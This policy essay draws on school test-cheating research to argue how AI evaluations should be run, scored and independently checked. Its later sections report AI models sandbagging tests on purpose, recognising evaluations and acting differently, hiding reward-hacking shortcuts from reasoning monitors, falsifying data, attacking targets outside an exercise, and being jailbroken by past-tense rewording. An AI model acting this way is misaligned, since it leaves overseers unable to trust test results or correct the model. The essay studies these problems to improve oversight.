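Training a model to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails to make it refuse the same requests in different words. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people used to do such things. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but for 88% of them it complied with at least one of 20 past-tense versions. The researchers also showed that adding past-tense examples to the training data can fix this particular weakness. But a developer who keeps adding whatever form of question the last test used is doing much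 the same as a teacher who bases lessons on old exam papers.

Broader training can work better. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that it had trained filters on artificial examples in many languages and styles, including the styles of known attacks. The 183 outsiders it invited to defeat a prototype had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a single method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so a law that requires tests of refusals should also require questions the model ought to answer.

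Regulators could publish the kinds of behaviour they want, with plenty of examples, and encourage developers to train on them. They would need to keep some forms of request out of the published material. A model that refuses 97% of harmful requests in the published forms has probably learned the intended behaviour if it also refuses 95% in the hidden forms, but it has mostly learned the examples if it refuses only 60% in the hidden forms.

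Keeping questions hidden matters most for safety evaluations. A model that has practised the requests in a safety evaluation may score as safer than it is, and people outside the company bear the risk. Practising the hacking tasks in a capability evaluation may instead make a model seem more dangerous than it is, which may lead the developer to take unnecessary precautions.

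## Running and scoring the test

Even good questions produce misleading scores if someone gives the test-takers the answers or marks their work too generously. American schools usually gave state tests to their own pupils, so their staff could do both. In Chicago in the 1990s, the test papers reached each school a week or two early, and the principal or a colleague kept them. After the exam, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray pencil marks and darkening faint answers before sending them to the district. A dishonest teacher could read the questions in advance, give hints during the exam or change answers afterwards.

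### How two economists detected cheating in Chicago

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) examined the multiple-choice answers of Chicago pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000 to find classrooms that showed two signs of cheating at once.

One sign was a jump in scores that did not last. They ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for the same pupils' gain a year later. They then calculated

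(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

An average class scores 0.5² + (1 − 0.5)², or 0.5. An excellent teacher's pupils might rank at 0.95 this year and 0.5 the next, which gives 0.95² + (1 − 0.5)², or 1.15. If a teacher faked the same gain, the pupils might drop to 0.1 the next year, which gives 0.95² + (1 − 0.1)², or 1.71.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, so Jacob and Levitt looked for the most unlikely block of identical answers in each class and measured how improbable it was. They also checked how similar the class's answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

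Either sign can occur by chance, but if the two were unrelated, only one class in 400 would be in the top 5% for both. On each subject test, more than one in 100 was. The researchers attributed the excess to cheating. Depending on the cutoffs they used, they estimated that someone had cheated on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year.

Teacher cheating is probably more common than Jacob and Levitt's method detects. When they altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who corrects three answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected only 4% of cases. When the imitated teacher corrected six answers for half the class, it still detected fewer than 60%. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers whose pupils had made equally large gains.

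In spring 2002 the district let the researchers check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the ordinary test. The table shows how many points pupils had gained since the previous spring, according to each test. A typical Chicago class gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in mathematics on the ordinary test.

| Classrooms | Reading, ordinary test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, ordinary test | Mathematics, retest |
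|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Classrooms suspected of cheating lost nearly all of their extra gain on the retest, while those with apparently good teachers kept most or all of theirs. This is strong evidence because the researchers had sorted the classrooms before anyone saw the retest results.

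Cheating increased in weaker classes when Chicago raised the stakes of its tests. The base rate of cheating on a given test was 1.1%. In classes one standard deviation below average, the rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points when the city began putting weak schools on probation, and by about 0.7 points when it began holding back pupils who failed. Stronger classes showed no significant change.

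Teachers also cheated more when they had more opportunity. Classes that combined two grades took two different tests, so a teacher could not copy one set of answers onto every sheet. These classes were 65% less likely to show both signs. Teachers who tested their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, but the district allowed only third-grade teachers to do this, so part of the difference may come from something else about third grade.

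### New York teachers who marked their own pupils

New York's high-school pupils have to pass the Regents exams to graduate. For years, teachers at each pupil's own school marked the exams, including the essays. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

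Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimated how many scores teachers had raised. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores well away from a pass mark and used it to predict how many pupils should have scored near the mark. They then counted how many were missing just below it and how many extra pupils were just above it. In 1.6 million New York City exams from 2004 to 2010, teachers had raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or 6% of all scores. The state marked the tests for younger pupils, and their scores showed no such excess just above the pass mark.

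Part of the problem was a rule that required schools to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, just below a pass. Nobody rechecked papers that had barely passed, so the second marking could correct mistaken fails but not mistaken passes.

After newspapers exposed the pile-up in February 2011, the state banned this re-marking. It then ordered that from 2013 schools stop marking their own pupils' exams, and some New York City schools made the change early in a pilot. The table shows the share of near misses that teachers raised to a pass in each June's exams.

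| Year | Who marked | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, with near misses marked again | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, with no second marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Teachers from other schools in the pilot; own school elsewhere | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Teachers from other schools | About zero | About zero |

The 2012 results are the most persuasive because students at similar schools took the exams in the same month under different marking rules. But re-marking was still banned, so the study cannot show whether outside marking would have been enough without the ban.

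Pressure on schools seems to have had little to do with teachers raising scores that fell just short of passing. Teachers raised 60% of near misses before federal and city officials began to judge high schools by these exams, and 42% afterwards. Teachers at schools that missed their federal targets raised almost exactly the same share as those at schools that met them, and teachers at schools where staff could earn bonuses raised slightly less than others. Dee and colleagues think most of the teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The practice helped some pupils and harmed others. A raised score made a pupil 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for an advanced diploma, apparently because some pupils moved on without mastering the basics.

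Removing the official consequences of a test may therefore do little to make marking honest. Engineers who have spent a year on an AI model may also want it to pass, even if no bonus or fine depends on the result.

### Pressure from above in Atlanta

In Atlanta, the pressure came from the school district's leaders. Staff at the Governor's Office of Student Achievement in Georgia had noticed that pupils at several schools did suspiciously well when they retook a mathematics test in summer 2008. The office's *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009) named six schools with gains of 41 to 76 points, two of them in Atlanta. The office later had the test company count how often someone had changed a wrong answer to a right one on the 2009 state tests.

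The governor then appointed special investigators. Their *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* reports that 52 of the city's 90 elementary and middle schools had extreme numbers of these corrections in more than a fifth of their classes, compared with only 54 of about 1,800 schools elsewhere in Georgia. The investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and identified 178 educators who had taken part, including 38 principals. Eighty-two of the educators confessed.

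*Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, 2011) gives pressure to meet targets as the main cause of the cheating. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, had offered cash bonuses to staff at schools that met them, according to Education Week. One teacher admitted cheating for fear of punishment and said the district "is run like the mob" (KUNC, *Governor's Report Details Widespread, Organized Cheating In Atlanta Schools*, 2011). Thousands of pupils missed the extra teaching they needed because their scores were falsely high.

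District leaders had received clear warnings by early 2006. But their internal investigations office was not independent, and staff had little confidence in it. The first person to report cheating to the governor's team had told superiors months earlier, who quickly cleared the accused and reprimanded the accuser. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011) reported that area superintendents silenced whistle-blowers and rewarded subordinates who met their goals by any means.

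Prosecutors indicted 35 educators, and a jury convicted 11 in 2015. Hall denied wrongdoing and died before she could stand trial. The last five defendants apologised and gave up their appeals to avoid prison, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

Atlanta was an extreme case, so it cannot show how common such cheating is. But together with New York, it suggests that people may falsify results because their managers demand it or because they want to help. In both places, they could do this because they handled the papers themselves, and outsiders discovered this from records that the schools did not control.

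### How AI developers test their own models

AI developers choose most of their own tests, run them, decide how to score the answers and write the reports. When they use outsiders, they typically hire them as contractors, according to a 2025 news article, *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that companies also use their results for marketing and to influence regulation, and object to calling these tests "standards" because the word implies that a recognised body of experts has agreed on them.

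A developer can change a test result substantially, without altering any answers, by choosing how many attempts at each task to count. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. It will complete about 10% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten independent attempts. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the first will badly underestimate what an attacker who can keep trying could do with the model.

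The number of attempts is one part of *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. They can also give the model better instructions, tools or extra training. Developers have a strong incentive to do this well when they are advertising a model's ability, but when they are measuring a dangerous ability, a half-hearted effort produces a lower score, which suits them better. An outsider will struggle to tell whether the tester was careless, rushed or dishonest.

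In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics exam. The chart gave Grok's score when it answered each question 64 times and submitted its most common answer, but left out OpenAI's score under the same method. OpenAI's model scored higher when only first answers counted. OpenAI itself announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI measured about 10% with the version released later. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems.

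Outside evaluators have often had too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some staff and outside groups for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in its results for OpenAI's o3 that it had worked quickly and given the model only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

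METR had better access to GPT-5 in August 2025, including the model's written reasoning. But because OpenAI had shared confidential information, its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. There is no sign that they removed an inconvenient finding, though readers could not check this.

Evaluators also need to stay on good terms with the companies they test. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they are careful about what they say because "we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). Her account is second-hand, but evaluators who need continued access have an obvious incentive to be careful.

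Evaluators that refuse AI companies' money can still have conflicts of interest. METR says it takes no funding from leading developers, but it depends on them for access, and its staff know people who work there. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes criticism of METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to a researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation ended.

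### The case for letting developers test their own models

Developers know their models better than anyone, and few outsiders have comparable skills. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise, and both AI companies and safety officials say former employees make good evaluators. Developers worry that outsiders could leak a model's weights or dangerous details from a weapons test. They also test many versions of a model during training, when waiting weeks for an outside result would be impractical.

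The Regents reform is a good answer to the argument about expertise. New York used teachers from other schools, who knew the subjects equally well but did not know the pupils. An AI law could likewise use people with experience at AI companies, as long as they do not judge their own employer's model or one they helped to build. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. That would supply the expertise, but a rival might score a model unfairly or learn trade secrets, which was much less of a risk between New York schools.

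The security argument is sound, but it mostly concerns where the test takes place. Outside evaluators can work on the developer's premises and computers, as the Chicago retests took place in the pupils' own schools. The speed argument is also sound for everyday testing, which a law can leave to developers. The law can require outsiders only for the few results that determine whether a model may be released or what protections it needs.

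### Choosing and paying the evaluator

School testing provides little evidence about who should pay an evaluator, because states hired the test companies and schools had no say. There is better evidence from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there in which some factories received a randomly assigned auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements.

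Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher, much as Regents scores clustered at 65. Auditors in the experiment were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

The Massachusetts amendment bans fees that depend on the findings, but a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. A safer arrangement would have developers pay into a fund and the regulator assign evaluators. The main difficulty is that few people are qualified. With only three or four capable groups, a developer could get to know each of them even under random assignment, so the regulator would also need to check the evaluators' work.

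California has begun by regulating the evaluators. In September 2026 its governor signed one law on standards for the organisations that employ them and another that creates a public register. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the register bill would require auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for outsiders to assess them. The state would also keep complaints about an auditor until ten years after the auditor leaves the register, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Complaints are likely to come from dissatisfied clients and from people who think an auditor was too soft, so the state will need to judge each complaint by the evidence. The governor also asked a group of experts whether evaluators should work permanently inside AI companies.

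### Access, testing rules and marking

School testing offers little guidance on access, since an examiner can test a pupil without the school's help. An AI evaluator needs the developer to supply the model, the computing power and often a version without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide what the model can do. The Atlanta case shows, however, that voluntary cooperation is unreliable once results look bad. Hall promised full cooperation, but the district was slow to produce documents and claimed legal exemptions that did not exist. A law should therefore guarantee a minimum testing period and specify in advance what access evaluators will get. It should also let them publish without the developer's approval, with only secrets removed under rules that the regulator enforces.

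Georgia set detailed rules for testing conditions. Teachers who read questions to young children had to read each one exactly twice, with no change of tone that might suggest the answer. These rules did not prevent cheating, but they made clear what counted as cheating. An AI evaluation plan could similarly fix the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rules before testing starts. Fixed rules have a drawback in AI, because halfway through testing an evaluator may find a better way to bring out a dangerous ability. The evaluator should be free to try it and report the results of both methods.

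The evidence from schools is strongest on marking. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it completes at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks, and it completes 21. The developer's staff review the 21 successes and disqualify three tasks as flawed, so the count falls to 18. Even if they are right about all three, corrections can only lower the score unless someone also checks the 19 failures for tasks that the model failed only because the testing software crashed. New York's rule on second marking had the same defect, and abolishing it removed most of the false passes.

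An AI law could require anyone who rechecks a result to examine successes and failures equally. The people who settle disputed answers should not work for the developer and, if possible, should not know how close the model is to the threshold. Software marks many AI tests, which removes favouritism towards a particular answer. But someone still has to write the marking rules, and a person outside the developer should approve them before the test.

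### Records and repeat tests

To detect cheating, Jacob and Levitt needed every pupil's answer to every question over several years, because average scores alone were not enough. The Atlanta investigators needed the original answer sheets with their erasures. An AI evaluation similarly needs a complete record of what the model did in each attempt, along with the settings and the exact model version. The record should include every run the developer started, even those it abandoned. Otherwise, the developer could stop a run that was going badly and report the next one. Developers could send these records to the regulator automatically as each run proceeds. If a test has secret questions, the outside evaluator should keep the records instead.

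Watching a test as it happens may help too. Dee and colleagues cite a study by Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, who found that cameras in Romanian exam rooms significantly reduced fraud. A developer could run some required tests itself while an outsider watches.

The regulator could also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, as Jacob and Levitt did in Chicago. Suppose a developer reports 100 test results, 20 of them misleading, and the regulator repeats ten of the tests at random. If a repeat always exposes a misleading result, the regulator has a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only five results are misleading, the chance falls to 42%, so the regulator should always repeat the few tests that matter most and choose the rest at random. But repeating tests will not reveal every problem, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

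Some misconduct will not appear in the records, and only employees will know about it. California already forbids large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal channel. Atlanta's school staff could also report internally, but their complaints went back to the people they were complaining about. Many confessed to the governor's investigators, who came from outside the district and had instructions that teachers who told the truth should not face criminal charges. An AI regulator could offer similar protection to employees who report a falsified test, including one they helped to falsify.

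## Tests that reward low scores and models that recognise a test

In Chicago, cheating teachers changed students' wrong answers to right ones. An AI developer may instead want a low score. If an evaluator is measuring how well a model can break into computer systems, a high score could force the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. A regulator who borrowed only the methods that catch inflated school scores could miss scores that were deliberately lowered.

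Some AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves well in tests may therefore behave differently with customers, even if its developer ran every test honestly.

### Dangerous abilities that a test understates

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 40% of a set of 40 hacking tasks. Evaluators test one model four times, putting more work into elicitation each time.

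| What the evaluators do | Tasks completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model short instructions | 8 | 20% |
| Add better instructions and software tools | 14 | 35% |
| Also allow several attempts at each task | 18 | 45% |
| Also train the model on similar tasks | 22 | 55% |

A developer that stops after the first test can truthfully report 20%, half the level that triggers the safeguards. The usual margin of error accounts only for the luck of which tasks the evaluators picked. For 8 successes out of 40, it runs from about 8% to 32%, which makes the result look safe even though more elicitation raised the model's score by 35 points, to 55%. Even 55% may be too low, since the last step added ten points and nobody has tried another.

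Safeguards that may be sensible for a public product can also make a model look weaker than it is. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because it either refused some of their questions or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers can avoid this by testing a version without safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, such a version scored within the range for one of the company's danger thresholds on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but a regulator would want to know whether Anthropic would have discounted a low score as readily. Anthropic also warned in its *2025 pilot risk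 report* that it lacked high confidence in how well it had brought out abilities related to sabotage.

There is no public evidence that a developer has deliberately held down a score, and some developers have published unwelcome results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity ability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. A developer that expected a ban would have much more reason to want a low score than OpenAI did, because OpenAI's own rules allowed the release and skill in cybersecurity attracts customers.

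### Schools that wanted low scores and pupils who did not try

Schools can gain from low starting scores when officials judge them by pupils' progress. If a pupil's true score is 50 at the start and 70 at the end, the school has added 20 points. If the school records the starting score as 40, it appears to have added 30.

England created this incentive when it judged primary schools partly by pupils' progress between the ages of seven and eleven. Teachers assessed their own pupils at seven, so a school that kept them until eleven benefited from marking them harshly. Infant schools, whose pupils leave at seven, benefited from marking generously. Junior schools, which take pupils from infant schools, tended to have poor progress scores. That fits the incentives, although differences in teaching may have contributed. The government has since moved the starting assessment to pupils' first weeks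 at school and does not tell schools the scores. But teachers still give the assessment, so they still have a motive to mark harshly.

Pupils can also lower a score by not trying. Uri Gneezy, John List and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Success in Education*, gave some American pupils $25 just before a 25-question mathematics test and took back a dollar for each wrong answer. The pupils had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test. American scores rose enough to move the country from 36th to 19th in an international ranking. The same offer made little difference in Shanghai, where pupils were apparently already trying. Researchers disagree about how hard pupils try on NAEP.

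The American pupils were probably indifferent to the test, and $25 was enough to change that. A developer that profits from a low score has a reason to seek one, so it needs closer supervision.

### Checking how hard the evaluators tried

A capability evaluation should report the score at each level of effort, as in the hacking example, and evaluators should continue until more effort hardly raises the score. There is always something else to try, so the law also needs a stopping point. One option is to match the resources of the attackers lawmakers worry about. If they fear criminal gangs with $100,000 to spend, evaluators should spend at least that much on elicitation.

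A regulator could also give a second team the opposite incentive by paying it a bonus for each extra task it gets the model to complete. That team would be tempted to exploit faults in the marking software, so somebody else would have to check its successes. If the second team raises the score from 20% to 22%, the first team probably tried hard enough. If it raises the score to 55%, the regulator should use the higher figure and find out why the first team's score was so low.

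A warning sign that is easier to check is a mismatch between related abilities. Developers want high programming scores because they help to sell a model, and hacking uses many of the same skills. If a new model is far better than the previous one at programming but no better at hacking, the evaluators should test its hacking again. The first result may still be right, because some developers deliberately leave dangerous material out of the training data.

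### How well models recognise tests

Pupils know when they are taking an exam. This does little harm, because exams measure what pupils can do when they try. It would matter much more in a test of how pupils behave when no teacher is watching, and many AI safety evaluations try to measure how models behave when unobserved. School inspections are a closer comparison. Inspectors in England usually give schools about a day's notice, which limits preparation, but teachers still know when an inspector is watching them.

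AI researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It can distort a test even if the model has nothing like human motives. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and temporarily cut emissions.

They illustrate the problem with a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its programming model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims the company did not intend. A misaligned model would put a security flaw into 1% of its work. If the model passes 1,000 tests without a flaw, the chance that it is misaligned falls to less than 1 in 20,000, because a misaligned model would have only about a 0.004% chance of passing them all (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But if a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave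 well, it would pass too, and the chance remains 50%.

Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. If the model recognises 95% of 1,000 tests, only the other 50 can reveal misalignment. If it passes all 1,000, the chance that it is misaligned is still about 38%.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models recognise tests by showing 12 models 746 conversation records, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asking which were which. Its main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older ones.

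The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on how well models would notice tests without being asked, because they asked the models directly. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The ordinary conversations came from public collections and may not resemble any company's real traffic. The choice of model that wrote the ordinary conversations also explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none.

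Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can also count how often this reasoning mentions a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did. The count misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.

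Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, it did so in 50.6%. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time.

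Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions because the model recognised the test. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognised all three basic scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment for the same reason. A law that requires a report should allow evaluators to decline for this reason, and should then treat the model as untested.

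### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it does with customers. Studies disagree on how often this happens. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI models were less likely to break rules covertly because they were aware of being evaluated. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a good safety score, but it does not show that the score is wrong.

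Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes models that acted less safely because they thought they were being tested on their skill at deception. The UK government's AI Security Institute met a related problem when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises on a simulated internet. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the internet was simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behaviour. If the model attacks only what it correctly believes is fake, the test overstates the danger. But the institute noted real incidents in which other developers' models wrongly called parts of their environment simulated and then went outside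 their limits.

OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by reusing 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to AI models. It removed the last step of each conversation and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. Another model simulated the software tools' replies. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's.

Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, so Astra might have looked better only because it noticed more of the tests. OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check misses cases in which a model recognised a test without saying so, but it makes awareness a less likely explanation for the difference. The simulated records were also fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed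 a model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

### Deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly in a test. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test along with documents that gave them a reason to score either well or badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly. Because Apollo created the motive, the experiment shows that the model could sandbag but not how often it would in ordinary testing.

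Kovařík and colleagues reproduce some reasoning by the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a similar biology test. The reasoning began with a plan to give enough wrong answers to stay below a 50% limit, then raised the possibility that the test was really about ethics, and the model submitted the correct answers instead. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have noticed nothing unusual.

By 2026, reading a model's reasoning was no longer a dependable check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers instructed it to, but OpenAI did not report that Astra did so unprompted. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1. That is mildly reassuring, but the company also found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at completing hidden tasks without detection.

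Extra training may be a better check than monitoring. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues (2024) taught models to perform badly unless a question included a password. Training on a few good answers was often enough to restore the models' full ability without the password. Evaluators need good answers to train on, and the ability might be harder to restore in a model that had come to sandbag in some other way. Still, the extra training protects against both careless evaluators and sandbagging models. A developer that prefers a low score has little reason to do it, so the law should require it.

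### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A developer can also spoil its own evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good mark without doing the task properly, for instance by disabling the software that checks the work.

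The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by counting related terms in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% over the run. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

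In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and Google did not use it in any product, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a leading model. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar case at OpenAI, where a model that was penalised for deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour.

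These are examples of Campbell's law, the principle that people corrupt an indicator by using it for control. The model's reasoning was a fairly good guide to its shortcuts until mentioning them lowered the model's score. The reasoning then became a worse guide, and the model kept taking shortcuts.

A teacher who drills pupils on last year's questions knows what the test rewards and chooses to exploit it. Nobody at Google made such a choice, and the model did not need to form a plan. Training software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to make responses that receive high marks more likely. Responses that mentioned shortcuts received lower marks, so the adjustments made them rarer. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that no person has to study the test and work out a response to it. A test changes a model only if the developer uses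 the results, directly or indirectly, in training or in choosing between versions, so the article goes too far in suggesting that models adapt to evaluations in general while taking them.

Atlanta's investigators could question teachers, and the threat of punishment may deter others. Neither questioning nor threats work on training software, so the main protection is to keep evidence of misconduct, such as a model's written reasoning, out of the scores used to train it. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave this run as an example of why. A law could require developers to record what their training rewarded and penalised, including anything rewarded or penalised by mistake. It should not fine them for each admission of misconduct in a model's reasoning, because the easiest way to avoid the fine would be to train models not to make admissions.

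### Whether AI models are easier to test than pupils

Unlike school examiners, AI evaluators can give one task to 10,000 identical copies of a model, none of which remembers the other attempts. Apollo did this with Astra on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 runs. With 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing any falsification.

Evaluators can also change one detail of a task and keep the rest the same. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Examiners can't retest the same pupil this way, because the pupil learns from the first attempt, so they have to compare different pupils and allow for the differences between them.

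These advantages are large for capability evaluations but smaller for safety evaluations, because repetition reduces random error but not bias. If a task looks like a test, running it 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but not of how it behaves in ordinary use. Varying the task helps only if the model takes some versions for ordinary use.

Researchers can partly get round this by examining the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical method could distinguish test questions from ordinary ones by the activity inside each of six models. It scored above 70% on the measure that Li and colleagues used. The method may reveal recognition that a model never mentions, although a score of 70% still means many mistakes.

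*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes another experiment, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. This is the most direct answer so far to the Volkswagen problem, but they had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. An outside evaluator would not have that advantage and would also need access to the model's internals, which the European Commission can demand but California's law does not guarantee.

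## Checking school score gains against a second test

Erasure counts catch altered answer sheets, and a model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has recognised a test, but each method finds only one kind of problem. Education researchers also check whether pupils who improved on the accountability test improved on an audit test too, which works even if the researchers don't know what went wrong.

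### How the comparison works

In the vocabulary example, a pupil who had been taught the 40 words on the test scored 100%. If a second examiner picks another 40 words at random, the pupil will get about 24 right, and anyone who sees both scores will know that the first was misleading. Likewise, if a state's pupils have become better at mathematics, their scores should rise on any sensible mathematics test.

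Tests use different scales, so researchers divide the gain on each test by the standard deviation (SD) of its scores. They can then subtract one gain from the other:

inflation = gain on the accountability test (in SD) − gain on the audit test (in SD)

Suppose a state's average rises from 500 to 540 on its own test, which has a standard deviation (SD) of 100, and from 220 to 223 on an audit test with an SD of 30. The gains are 0.40 SD and 0.10 SD, so inflation is 0.30 SD. Three-quarters of the gain on the state test did not carry over to the audit test.

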